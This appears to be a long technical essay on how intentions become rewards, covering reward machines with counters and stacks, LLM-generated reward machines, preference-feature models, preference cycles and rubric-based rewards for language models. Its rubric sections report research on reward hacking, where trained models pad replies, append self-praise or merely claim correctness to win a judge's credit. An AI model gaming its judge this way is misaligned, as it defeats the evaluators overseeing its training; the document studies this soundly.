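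Adding states raises the largest count a machine can track, but there is always a limit. Finite machines recognise exactly the regular patterns, which are those that a fixed amount of memory can check. Comparing two counts with no upper limit needs more memory than that. The vocabulary contains both "asked" and "knocks", so this is a structure gap.

In a real office, nobody is likely to ask more than three or four times, so a slightly larger machine would be enough. Any time limit on a run also limits the counts. In practice, the objection is therefore mostly about the machine's size.

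*Counting Reward Automata* (Bester, Rosman and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which an agent collects a random amount of mail, makes one coffee for each person with mail, and delivers everything. An ordinary reward machine needs a state for every combination of task stage and counts, so the number of states grows with the maximum amount of mail. The team needed complex algorithms to generate these machines, which are also hard to check for correctness. Their own machine has counters and needs three working states however much mail arrives.

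### Counters, stacks and richer symbols

A counter in one of these machines can go up or down by fixed amounts, and the machine can test only whether the counter is zero. For the knocking request, the counter goes up by one for each request and down by one for each knock. The robot may enter only when the counter is zero, and a further knock at zero breaks the rule. Two counters are enough to simulate any computer program, so a machine with two counters can check any pattern that a computer can.

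Learning becomes harder because the policy needs the counter values as inputs. If a run lasts up to 100 steps and the counter rises by at most one per step, a single counter can multiply the number of situations by 100, and two counters by 10,000. Bester and colleagues partly offset this by replaying each experience under every machine state and counter value. In a grid world where the agent had to match the number of visits to two letters, one trained policy then handled every count. Ordinary reward machines required a separate policy for each count and more experience overall.

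They also had ChatGPT produce a machine from an English request to deliver exactly one item of mail without breaking anything. That task does not need a counter, so the test shows little about whether language models can write the counting versions.

To reward an agent for following "Go back the way you came", a reward machine must record the whole route in order. *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) adds a stack, a pile of symbols that the machine can change only at the top. The machine adds each move to the stack on the way out and removes the moves in reverse order on the way back. A machine with one stack can express more than a machine with one counter, but less than a machine with two counters.

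A stack recording a route of 20 moves in four directions can take about a trillion forms, so Varricchione and colleagues let the policy use only the top few symbols. In a task where an agent had to fetch treasure from a maze and retrace its steps, the top symbol was enough because it determined the next move. Policies given only that symbol learned the task in all three mazes, the largest of which was 20 by 20 cells, while policies given the whole stack learned it only in the 5-by-5 maze.

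Counting machines did no better there, though the comparison put them at a disadvantage. They had to store the route as one large number, which took so many small additions that runs probably hit the limit on computing time. On Bester and colleagues' letter task, the best counting agent did about as well as the best stack agent.

Using only the top of the stack can also lose information. In a task where an agent had to order soap to match the number of paint stains, results got worse each time less of the stack was visible.

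Varricchione and colleagues mention two further extensions. First-order reward machines label each transition with a logical formula about objects, so a single label such as "the robot enters a room that has someone in it" could replace a separate proposition for every room. This allows richer descriptions of single events but doesn't let the machine express new patterns over time, so it doesn't help with counting. The labelling function would presumably have to identify the objects and their relations.

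An earlier design by Jothimurugan and colleagues adds numeric registers, which record how close the agent is to completing each subtask and supply intermediate rewards. A register could store the cup's greatest tilt so far, which would help with "carefully" if the person meant tilt. The policy would then probably have to depend on a continuous quantity as well as a state.

### Events that need a detector

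The request about the guest is easy to write as a formula: *always (upset implies not enter)*. A machine for it is smaller than the one for knocking. Counters and stacks don't help, because the difficulty is deciding whether "upset" is true. Camacho and colleagues assume a labelling function is available, and leave the programmer to choose the vocabulary and build the function where necessary.

As with reward code, the vocabulary gap remains if the simulator doesn't represent mood. On a real robot with a camera, someone could train a mood detector or use an existing one, but they would first have to decide which faces, voices or silences count as upset.

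Detector errors matter more in a reward machine than in a single-step reward, because one error can leave the machine in the wrong state for later steps. If a detector mistakes a dropped pen for a knock, the machine moves to Announced, and the robot can then walk in without breaking the rule.

### Machines written by language models

In *ARM-FM*, Creus Castanyer, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write the whole reward machine from a description of the task. GPT-4o also wrote a Python function for each proposition and a short instruction for each state, which the policy received as input. A second model criticised the drafts, though a person could do this instead. GPT-4o chose the propositions, but its functions could use only the simulator attributes listed in the prompt, such as the agent's position and what it was carrying.

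The tasks were grid worlds with keys and doors, mining a diamond in a world like Minecraft, and moving objects with a robot arm. On three long grid tasks, agents with these machines came close to the maximum reward while the baselines learned nothing. Some of the rewards included sensible precautions. In one grid world, the machine gives the agent 0.2 for picking up the key and deducts 0.2 for losing it, so the agent gains nothing by repeatedly picking it up and dropping it.

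In all these experiments, the agent also received the simulator's own reward for completing the task. The results therefore show that a generated machine can help an agent reach a goal that the simulator already rewards. They are weaker evidence that the machine would capture an intention that no existing reward measures.

People had to intervene in three of the seven groups of tasks that Creus Castanyer and colleagues list. In one, the reward machine had no transition for an agent that drops the key. In another, it gave too few intermediate rewards. In the third, which used a robot arm, the reward values encouraged the arm to grasp an object and then not move it, so a person rescaled them.

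Several open models wrote reward machines for another 1,000 grid tasks, and a language model judged whether the machines were correct, with no human intervention. Larger models did better, and Mistral-Small was better at writing valid machines than correct labelling code.

Some errors seem to have got through in the printed examples. The mining machine moves through wood, stone, iron and diamond in turn, but its reward list attaches all four rewards to the start state. Read literally, the list would reward only wood. The agent still learned the full sequence, so the training code probably interpreted the list differently. In a task with two locked doors, the function `entered_goal_room` checks whether the agent is in the leftmost five columns of the grid. That may be right for one layout, but the name would look just as convincing on a layout where the check was wrong.

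*RM-VLM* (Parac, Ardon and colleagues, 2026) replaces simulator attributes with images. The model Gemma-4-31B reads all the task descriptions for an environment, chooses a shared set of propositions and builds a reward machine for each task. It then labels recorded images by answering questions such as whether the drawer is open. The three environments had four tasks each: a grid of coloured shapes; a robot arm with a drawer, a window and a cube; and a room of balls and boxes. One task was to pick up three balls in a set order without ever picking up a box.

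The generated machines matched the experts' versions in 114 of 120 runs, and the other six were malformed. When the experts supplied the propositions, all 120 matched. This success depended on the model splitting each task into independent parts. When it had to write one machine for the whole task, it failed in all 30 runs on three robot-arm tasks whose steps can be done in more than one order.

Labelling was less reliable. In the grid world, 99.6% of labels were correct, but the robot-arm scenes were harder to label. The last column below gives the score for always choosing the more common answer.

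| Proposition | Labels correct | Always the commoner answer |
|---|---|---|
| Drawer unlocked | 98.3% | 51.8% |
| Window unlocked | 97.0% | 54.5% |
| Drawer open | 74.6% | 68.1% |
| Window fully open | 59.0% | 63.9% |
| Cube in drawer | 99.3% | 83.0% |

The locks are easy because a locked handle turns red. For the window, the model did worse than if it had answered "no" every time. A partly open window does not count as open, which may explain some of its errors.

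Parac and colleagues handle wrong labels by keeping a probability for each machine state instead of committing to one, and by using physical facts, such as that a locked drawer cannot open. With this method, policies opened both the drawer and the window on 98% of attempts, compared with 59% when the system treated every label as correct. They closed and locked both on 53% of attempts, compared with 97% when the labels were perfect. A different learning algorithm reached 92% with the imperfect labels, so the labels were only part of the difficulty.

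The team also added artificial errors to the labels in the grid world. On a task with ordering constraints, flipping 2% of the labels corrupted the machine's state in 46% of runs when the system treated every label as correct.

Even so, splitting a task into events worked much better than using the vision model to evaluate the whole task. When the task was to visit three triangles in order, the agent's success rate was 100% with a reward machine and 14% when the model evaluated only whether the agent had finished.

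Parac and colleagues did not test the full path from a sentence to a trained robot, because they trained these policies with propositions and reward machines that experts had written. They tested the generated ones separately. Their method also needs correct labels for some recordings to estimate how often the vision model is wrong about each proposition.

Parac and colleagues acknowledge that their machines cannot count. A detector that reported "the robot has knocked often enough" could do the counting outside the machine, but their prompt forbids counting propositions. It also asks for only the propositions needed to represent the tasks. Given the coffee request, the model would probably include "the guest is upset". The vision model would then have to detect whether this was true, and its accuracy would be unknown until someone had labelled some pictures of guests. Nothing would prompt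 the model to include "the coffee has spilled", because the office worker never mentioned spilling.

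## Rewards built from preference features

The office worker never mentioned spilling, but if shown two videos of the robot, one with the cup upright and one with it tilting, they would easily pick the upright one as better. A large family of methods learns from choices like this. A designer lists features, which are measurable aspects of behaviour, and the reward is a weighted sum of them. People's feedback sets the weights.

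For a whole run ξ, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, use a sum of this form:

$$R_w(\xi) = w_1\phi_1(\xi) + w_2\phi_2(\xi) + \dots + w_k\phi_k(\xi)$$

Each φ is the total amount of one feature over the run, without discounting, and each *w* is its weight. In one of their simulations, which is close to the coffee example, a robot arm carries a cup across a table. The features that matter are the cup's distance from a laptop, its distance from a person, its height above the table and how upright it stays. "Keep it away from the laptop" becomes a large weight on laptop distance, and "carefully" might become a weight on uprightness. The guest's mood isn't on the list, so no feedback can give it a weight. Merker and colleagues assume that a list of candidate features already exists, whether an engineer wrote it, an algorithm learned it or a language model proposed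 it.

### How choices and sentences set the weights

Most methods that learn from choices use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the probability that a person picks A over B:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(A) - R(B))}}$$

If two trips have equal rewards, the model gives each a 50% chance of being chosen. A trip whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance, and one whose reward is higher by 2 has an 88% chance. Fitting the model means finding the weights that make people's recorded choices most probable. Suppose two trips differ only in that one keeps the cup one unit more upright. If people choose that trip 73 times out of 100, the best-fitting weight for uprightness is about 1, and if they choose it 88 times, the weight is about 2. If they choose it every time, the best-fitting weight is infinite, so methods usually cap the weights or assume at the start that they are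 probably small.

Each comparison yields only one choice, and a sentence can carry more. Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, had pairs of people play a game. One player steered a robot that collected coloured shapes. The other could see what each shape was worth and sent chat messages after every round. The team's method turns each message into a sentiment score ζ and a vector *f* marking the features that the message refers to. It then assumes that

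$$\zeta \sim \mathcal{N}\big(f^\top w,\ \sigma^2\big)$$

In other words, the tone of a message should match the combined weight of the features it refers to, give or take some noise.

| Message | Features it refers to | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| "Keep it up excellent" | Everything the robot just collected | +17 |
| "Top left would have been better" | The objects in that corner | +17 |
| "The light-blue squares are high valued" | Blue squares | +13 |
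| "I think Yellow is bad" | Yellow objects | −16 |

With the team's settings, every weight starts at 0, and the message about blue squares raises the weight for blue squares to about 12.7. Praise is less precise: if the robot had just collected two pink squares and a blue circle, "Keep it up excellent" would raise the weights for both, even if the blue circle had been a mistake.

Another 148 people taught computer learners instead of human ones. The learner based on this formula earned 35% of the highest possible score, averaged over ten rounds, compared with 44% for human learners, who could also see the score. An extended version reached 43%. Its main additions were treating a bare mention such as "pink circles" as praise and lowering the weight of every feature a message left out.

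Treating silence as indifference made sense in the game, because only colour and shape mattered and the feature list covered both. In the office, the same rule would treat silence about spilling as a sign that spilling is unimportant. A complaint about something that isn't on the list, such as noise, would match no feature, so *f* would contain only zeros and the basic formula would leave every weight unchanged.

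People can also say directly which features matter to them. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024) combines verbal descriptions with comparisons of whole objects and of single features. If someone says they like a mushroom for its colour and shape, its weight probably doesn't matter to them. The method assumes that people have preferences about features, but the paper gives a counterexample: a person may prefer a football to a basketball without caring about bounciness, colour or size in themselves.

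### An omission that fits the data perfectly

Suppose a person values tidiness and quiet equally, with a weight of 1 on each, but the reward template for their cleaning robot includes only tidiness. In every training comparison, the tidy option is also the quiet one. The person's rewards for the two options are 2 and 0, so they pick the tidy one 88% of the time. A weight of 2 on tidiness alone predicts the same 88%, so the template fits the training data perfectly and would fit new comparisons of the same kind equally well.

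Later the robot has to choose between two options that separate the features:

| Option | Tidiness | Quiet | Person's reward | Template's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

The person prefers B, but a robot that maximises the template's reward chooses A. Another thousand comparisons of the old kind would only make the estimate of 2 more precise.

Adding "quiet" to the list is not enough to close this vocabulary gap, because any weights for tidiness and quiet that add up to 2 fit the training comparisons equally well, including 2 for tidiness and 0 for quiet. Someone also has to collect comparisons in which tidiness and quiet don't vary together. Merker and colleagues' targeted questions do roughly this for features already on the list.

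Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, found what looks like a real case in Community Alignment, a dataset of people's choices between chatbot responses. Responses that emphasised environmental sustainability had a win rate 34 percentage points lower, after allowing for length. People were probably rejecting irrelevant advice, which tended to occur together with sustainability in this dataset. For example, when someone asked for an elegant outfit for a formal event, the losing response told them to consider renting or thrift shopping. Hostility to environmentalism seems an unlikely explanation, because three quarters of the people choosing described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. A reward model trained on these choices could also penalise sustainability in answers to questions that are specifically about it.

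### When the list is complete but the sum is wrong

A weighted sum cannot express some intentions, such as thresholds, even when it includes every relevant feature. Suppose the office worker needs one unit of quiet to work and gains nothing from more. They would rather have an untidy office with one unit of quiet than a tidy one with none, so quiet must have the larger weight. But they would also rather have a tidy office with one unit of quiet than an untidy one with two, which would require tidiness to have the larger weight, so no pair of weights satisfies both preferences.

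Features can also interact. If the office worker likes coffee with both milk and sugar, or with neither, sugar makes a cup with milk better and a cup without milk worse, so the weight on sugar would have to be both positive and negative. Context causes a similar problem, because tidiness may matter most before a client's visit and quiet may matter most during a phone call.

These are structure gaps, and a designer can close each one with a new feature, such as "at least one unit of quiet", "milk and sugar together" or "tidy before a visit". But the list grows quickly, since 32 features make 496 possible pairs. The usual alternative is to let a neural network compute the reward from the raw behaviour or text. This allows thresholds and interactions, but the designer loses the readable weights.

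How much context matters seems to vary by dataset. Movva and colleagues compared a simple model that read only the chatbot's responses with one that also read how each response related to the user's request. The extra information raised the average AUC, a measure of prediction on which guessing scores 0.5 and perfection scores 1, from 0.717 to 0.726. The gain was larger on HH-RLHF, a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness, where AUC rose from 0.647 to 0.674. One can often infer the request from the response, which may explain why the average gain was small.

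### Preferences that go round in a circle

A cycle is harder to repair, because no reward function that gives each option a single number can express one. Take three cleaning robots, scored from 1 to 3:

| Robot | Tidiness | Quiet | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Someone who picks whichever robot is better in more respects will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. Under Bradley–Terry, choosing one robot over another more than half the time means that it has the higher reward. A's reward would therefore have to exceed B's, B's exceed C's, and C's exceed A's, which is impossible however the template computes rewards.

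The same cycle appears if three people vote and each cares about only one column, even though each voter is consistent. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012), a review, similarly explains that systematic cycles arise when different aspects decide different comparisons. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) adds near ties and groups of annotators who disagree as causes. Language models also produce cycles when researchers ask them to choose between pairs of items. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) attributes such apparent incoherence to a mixture of several consistent orderings.

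Bradley–Terry is appealing partly because a weighted sum is easy to fit. The likelihood of the data has a single peak (its logarithm is concave), so a simple uphill search finds the best weights. Makhijani and Ugander proved in *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (2018) that no parametric model with a log-concave likelihood can represent cycles, so any model that allows them is harder to fit.

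In the general preference model of Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, each response gets a vector instead of a single number. In two dimensions, the score that replaces the difference in rewards is

$$s(A \succ B) = a_1 b_2 - a_2 b_1$$

where *a* and *b* are the two vectors. If A, B and C are arrows of length 1 pointing 120 degrees apart, each beats the next with probability 70%, and the cycle closes. If the second number in every vector is the same constant, the score depends only on the difference between the first numbers, and the model reduces to Bradley–Terry. With enough dimensions it can represent any pattern of pairwise scores. Zhang and colleagues report near-perfect accuracy on cyclic data, on which Bradley–Terry did no better than guessing.

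Two dimensions aren't always enough. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) tested sets of four responses in which three formed a cycle and the fourth beat them all. The two-dimensional model failed to learn the cycle. In two dimensions, an arrow beats only the arrows within the half-turn on one side of it. Three arrows that form a cycle never fit within a half-turn, so no fourth arrow can beat all three.

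The starting data in that test scored each response on qualities such as helpfulness and honesty, and the researchers produced cycles by letting a different quality decide each comparison. Ordinary rewards could explain all the choices if someone recorded which quality decided each one. Many apparent cycles may therefore arise because the data omit whatever made one quality count more at that moment. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (Singh and Davidov, 2024) splits a set of comparisons into a part that fits a ranking and a part that doesn't, which would at least show how much a ranking leaves unexplained.

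If a person's preferences really are cyclic, no option is best, so training needs a different goal as well as a different model. Some methods look for the policy that does best against its strongest rival. If three robots form a cycle in which each beats the next equally often, that policy picks each robot a third of the time.

### Adding features that nobody listed

Engineers have long known that the list of features is the weak point. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2021) says that nobody can list in advance everything that users of a real robot might care about. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (2021) notes that hand-coded features have to be expressive enough to capture what people intend, and *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) drops predefined features.

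They let the user teach the missing feature. In their example, a robot carries a mug over a laptop and a person pushes the arm away. If the existing features can't account for the push, the robot asks for "feature traces". The person places the arm above the laptop, where the problem is worst, and moves it away until the distance feels comfortable. Every earlier point on the path counts as closer than every later one, so a path of 20 points yields 190 comparisons. A small neural network learns the new feature from these comparisons. The robot then adds the feature to the weighted sum with a starting weight of zero and uses the original push to update that weight.

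Bobu and colleagues found that this method generalised better than learning from full demonstrations and needed much less human input. The network still had to compute the feature from the positions of the joints and objects and the orientation of the robot's hand, so a user could teach it to measure distance from a laptop but not to recognise whether a guest was upset.

Language data has no list of joint positions to start from, and people disagree more. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, learn the features from the choices themselves and give each person *h* their own weights:

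$$r_h(x,y) = \langle \phi(x,y),\, w_h \rangle$$

Here *x* is the request and *y* is the response. A language model learns φ from the choices of many people, each labeled with who made it. For a new user, the features stay fixed, and a few choices are enough to fit that user's weights. Nobody has to explain their reasons. When the team learned the features without these labels and then fitted individual weights, the result was no better than a single reward for everyone.

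The main experiments used simulated people. The team defined 13 simple features, such as a response's length or its number of adverbs, and each simulated person either liked or disliked each one. Given ten choices from a new person, the method correctly predicted about 70% of that person's other choices. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, given the same ten choices in their prompts, did no better than chance. In a more realistic test that used existing reward models as the users, the method matched or beat the alternatives in most cases.

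### Features with names

Barreto and colleagues' learned features are columns of numbers, and a person who wants to know what is missing needs to know what is there. Movva and colleagues' method produces names. It represents each pair of responses by the difference between their embeddings, which are numerical summaries of their text. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes each input using only a few of its available features, then learns 32 features and uses about four for each pair. GPT-5 looks at pairs where a feature is strong and describes it in words, and a second model checks whether the description predicts the feature on other pairs. Finally, a regression estimates how each feature *z* affects the choice:

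$$P(\text{first response wins}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma\, \ell)$$

Here σ is the same S-shaped curve as in Bradley–Terry, and ℓ is the difference in length.

To see how much the features explained, the team compared them with a reward model trained on the same choices. The last column below shows the features' improvement over guessing as a share of the reward model's improvement.

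| Dataset | Reward model (AUC) | Features (AUC) | Share of the improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 0.716 | 0.700 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.722 | 0.671 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.769 | 0.687 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.833 | 0.717 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.789 | 0.587 | 30% |

The average over these five datasets was 67%. These percentages are shares of what a reward model can predict, which is itself limited. On LMArena, where people vote between chatbots, the features predict almost as well as the reward model, but the reward model doesn't predict votes well.

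The method also found preferences that few designers would have listed. On LMArena, refusing a request lowered a response's win rate by 31 points, and many of the refused requests were for sexual or otherwise harmful material. When the team reversed up to 1,000 of these choices and retrained a reward model, its accuracy on a safety test rose from 9% to 46%, with no loss elsewhere. Designers should therefore not reward every feature that predicts people's choices.

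*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) uses a similar technique inside the reward model and has GPT-4o label the features. One feature responds to calculations and programming, and another to privacy and respect.

In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, a language model proposes the features directly. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) give the model pairs of responses, along with the human choice for each pair, and ask for principles that would explain the choices, such as "select the more polite output". The system merges near-duplicates, has a language model apply each principle to all the pairs, and keeps the principles that agree with the human choices more often than they disagree. The aim is a short list that lets a language model reproduce as many of the original choices as possible.

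It is hard to measure how much such a list explains, because the model that applies the principles has preferences of its own. GPT-4o matched human choices from the AlpacaEval dataset about as often without principles as with them. The team therefore reversed every choice. GPT-4o then agreed with 27% of the reversed choices without principles, and with 66% of new reversed choices when given principles learned from 65 pairs. The principles clearly carried information about the choices, but they left a third unexplained.

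Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that their lists are simplifications, that different lists may fit equally well, and that a principle can match people's choices without being the reason for them. For example, preferring the "overly lengthy" response matches 58% of the choices in PRISM, but hardly anyone would give that as a reason.

Movva and colleagues compared the two approaches on five datasets, using the top ten features from each approach per dataset. Of their own 50 features, 43 were statistically significant predictors of choices, compared with 28 of the 50 from *Inverse Constitutional AI*. The latter method also missed LMArena's bias against refusals, and its principles tended to be broader, such as answering the question with specifics. Short lists of graded criteria like these can also serve directly as rewards.

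### What the unexplained part contains

The unexplained share doesn't measure what the features omit, as a change to the tidiness example shows. Suppose the tidy option is also the quiet one in half the training comparisons, and the untidy option is the quiet one in the other half. The person still values tidiness and quiet equally, so they pick the tidy option 88% of the time in the first half and 50% in the second, or 69% overall. A template with only tidiness must make the same prediction in both halves, so its fitted weight is about 0.8.

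The same 69% could come from people who care only about tidiness but often choose carelessly, or from a population in which 69 people out of 100 always want a tidy office and 31 always want an untidy one. Noise, a missing feature or disagreement could each account for the remaining 31%. The response to noise is better data, the response to a missing feature is to add it, and the response to disagreement is to use separate weights for different people.

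Labels showing who made each choice help to identify disagreement. Barreto and colleagues' bound on how far a model's error on new people can differ from its error in training contains the sum

$$\frac{1}{n}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(\ell \mid H)\big] + \mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[\ell \mid H]\big)$$

where ℓ is now the model's error on a single choice, *H* is the person and *n* is the number of choices per person. The left-hand term covers variation within each person's choices and shrinks as *n* grows. The right-hand term covers differences between people, and only recruiting more of them reduces its effect. Movva and colleagues found such a difference in Community Alignment, where most people preferred bulleted lists but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs.

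Variation in one person's choices still mixes noise with the effects of what the model leaves out. In the tidiness example, a person with stable values appears to choose tidiness rather unreliably. Barreto and colleagues simulated people who never made mistakes and whose choices followed exactly from a weighted sum. The method still failed to predict about 30% of those choices. These failures came from imperfectly learned features and from having only ten choices to fit each person's weights, not from noise in the choices.

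The proportions are unknown for real people. Movva and colleagues suggest that part of the gap between their features and the reward models comes from qualities that depend on the request, such as whether an answer is correct. They also checked 5,000 explanations people had written for their choices. About 60% mentioned at least one of the features active in the pair being compared, versus 33% for randomly chosen inactive features. Some of the other 40% may point to missing features, but many explanations were brief or vague, and people are not very good at describing their own reasons.

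A small remainder isn't reassuring either. In the original version of the tidiness example, the tidy option was always the quiet one, so the template with only tidiness predicts every choice as accurately as the person's true reward would. A reward model trained on the same comparisons could do no better, and the features would therefore explain 100% of what there was to predict.

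## Rubrics and checklists as rewards for language models

Findeis and colleagues started from people's choices and worked back to a short list of principles. With a rubric, someone writes the list first, and training rewards a language model for meeting it. Each item, or criterion, is an ordinary sentence with a weight. A second language model, the judge, reads a reply and marks every criterion as met or unmet. The reward is the weight of the criteria met, as a share of the total:

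$$R(x,y) = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, s_i(x,y)}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}$$

Here *x* is the request, *y* is the reply, and *s* is 1 if the judge marks the criterion as met and 0 if not. Criteria that describe faults can have negative weights.

Take the request "My baby has a fever" and a rubric of five criteria:

| Criterion | Weight | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that a baby under three months with a fever needs urgent care | 3 | Met | Met |
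| Lists warning signs, such as trouble breathing | 3 | Met | Met |
| Explains how to take a baby's temperature | 2 | Unmet | Met |
| Recommends regular feeds | 1 | Unmet | Met |
| Recommends light clothing | 1 | Unmet | Met |

Reply A is four sentences long and opens with the advice about urgent care. It scores 6 out of 10, or 0.6. Reply B scores 10 out of 10, but it puts 2,000 characters about thermometers, feeding and clothing before that advice. For the parent of a sick six-week-old, B is the worse reply, and training on this rubric would make replies like it more common.

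*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a similar result from real training. After rubric training, a model answered the same request with about 10,900 characters. The reply failed both criteria that physicians had written for the case, one of which was that the referral should not be buried in verbose text.

### A sentence instead of a sensor

Rubrics seem to escape the limits of the earlier templates, because any sentence can be a criterion. A designer can write "Carries the cup carefully" without a variable for tilt, or "comes back later if the guest is upset" without a mood detector. A sentence can also state an order, a threshold or an exception. A one-line criterion would fix even the fault in reply B: "Puts the advice about urgent care first and keeps the rest short." If someone can put an intention into words, a rubric can state it, so leaving it out is a mistake in writing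 the rubric, not a limit on what rubrics can express. A designer could even write a single criterion, "The reply is what this parent needs."

That criterion states the whole intention, but training maximises the judge's scores, which depend on how the judge interprets the sentence. The judge now has to connect the words to what happened, and to grade careful carrying it still needs a log or video of how the cup moved. Chatbot replies are easier to grade because the judge can read all of the text, although it still has to decide what the text means and whether it is true.

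Judges seem least reliable on the open-ended terms that make rubrics attractive. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had Gemini-3-Flash grade 100 synthetic chatbot conversations. It matched the reference label 87% of the time for factual accuracy, but only 38–58% of the time for satisfaction, helpfulness, naturalness and specificity. These figures overstate the gap, because those four criteria had more than two possible grades and the judge was usually within one step of the label. When two judges graded research reports, they disagreed on 28% of the criteria about critical analysis and on about 15% of those about listing items or depth. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found higher agreement in a manual audit. People and GPT-4o agreed on 91% of criteria by weight, and their disagreements were mostly about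 completeness, specificity and clarity.

The same judge can also give different verdicts on the same reply. If every reply has a 50% chance of passing some criterion, a single round of grading will appear to separate good replies from bad ones. *RAR^2* (2026) tests for this by grading each reply several times. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with physician-written criteria, unstable criteria made up more than 40% of the training signal. Having the judge always output its most probable wording made the verdicts steadier but lowered agreement with experts by more than 15%.

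Dropping unreliable criteria during training raised a small model's HealthBench score from 46.2 to 49.7. However, a filter like this could also drop a criterion such as "carefully" because it is hard for judges to apply, and the rubric would again omit it. Designers can prevent this by marking chosen criteria as protected.

A judge can be consistent and still measure the wrong thing. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested a criterion requiring a reply to answer the question, stay in scope and suit the person. The judge marked it unmet for 54% of an untrained model's replies. Deleting each reply's key sentence raised that only to 57%, while adding extra rubric terms raised it to 82%. The judge was mostly detecting padding rather than poor fit.

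Models can also learn to write what a judge will accept. *MetaRubric* (2026) calls it "Vacuous Credit" when a judge passes a generic statement that omits the required information. *OPD Before RL* (2026) found that judges could give high scores to replies that merely claimed to be correct. In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026), one rubric-trained policy ended 133 of 541 replies with a summary or self-assessment, compared with 10 for the untrained model. The trained policy also failed 63% of the instructions about capital letters, largely because of the text it added around its answers.

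A better judge reduces these errors considerably. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models with a weak judge and a strong one, and had three frontier models check the criteria that each judge newly marked as met. On medical questions, the share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training with the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one, GPT-OSS-120B.

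### Criteria that nobody wrote

Even a perfect judge can apply only the criteria on the list. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* that rubric writers mostly describe what a good answer contains, and that some faults appear only after training begins. For example, models in an earlier project started to praise their own replies with phrases like "The following advice is the most relevant", which someone writing a rubric beforehand would have little reason to forbid.

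This method adds criteria to the rubric during training. For each request, it samples replies from the current model and from an earlier version. o3-mini compares the replies in pairs and writes new weighted criteria for differences that the rubric doesn't cover. After eight comparisons, the method removes duplicates and adds the remaining criteria, about eight, to the rubric for that training step.

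Rezaei and colleagues give the example of a question about testing for carbon dioxide, with a single criterion worth 9 points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. Two replies get full marks. One adds an irrelevant fact about solubility, and the other adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, which they treat as a strength that the rubric missed. But sulphur dioxide also turns limewater milky, so a new criterion for specificity would reward a mistake. Comparing replies reveals a difference, but the model still has to judge which reply is better.

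The team trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with human-written rubrics, with and without the added criteria:

| Test | Before training | Human-written rubrics | With added criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval win rate | 30.0 | 46.4 | 55.0 |
| AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | 28.2 | 28.0 | 30.4 |
| Arena-Hard win rate | 50.0 | 52.4 | 56.5 |
| GPQA-Diamond accuracy | 34.7 | 36.2 | 38.1 |

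Language models scored the benchmarks in the first three rows, while GPQA-Diamond has fixed answers. Adjusting for length removes all of the AlpacaEval gain from human-written rubrics and most of the further gain from the added criteria. Comparing pairs of replies to find missing criteria still worked better than examining one reply at a time, a method that reached an unadjusted win rate of 48.1.

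People should probably read the new criteria too. One example pairs a question about making a chemical from glyoxal with new criteria about protecting human neurons. The mismatch may be only in the figure, but the method has no step that would reliably catch such a mismatch.

Rezaei and colleagues also prove a limit on how much missing criteria can distort training:

$$\lVert g_U - g_R \rVert_2 \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta \rVert^2}\;\,\lVert w_I \rVert_1$$

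The left side is the distance between the training step under the true reward and the step under the rubric. On the right, the square root measures how sensitive the model's replies are to its parameters, and the last factor is the total weight of the missing criteria. Halving that weight halves the largest possible distance. The proof assumes that the true reward is itself a weighted sum of criteria and that the judge applies them correctly. In practice, the total weight of the missing criteria is unknown.

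Expert rubrics make it possible to measure, at least partly, how much generated criteria cover. In *The Coverage Selection Gap*, Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) had a language model write criteria for due-diligence reports, which examine a company or supplier before a deal. The system searched the documents in several ways, such as going through contract provisions or following one name across files. It produced 336 to 478 candidate criteria per task, which matched 87.6% of the experts' criteria. Each new way of searching added 6 to 10 percentage points to this coverage, while generating more candidates in the old ways added at most 1.5.

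When the system cut the list to a usable length of 60 candidates, coverage of the experts' criteria fell from 87.6% to 34.9%. The length limit did not cause the drop, since a selector with access to the expert rubric needed no more than 60 candidates to cover the same 87.6%. The system ranked each candidate by its similarity to its nearest neighbours, which favours points that come up repeatedly over those that come up once.

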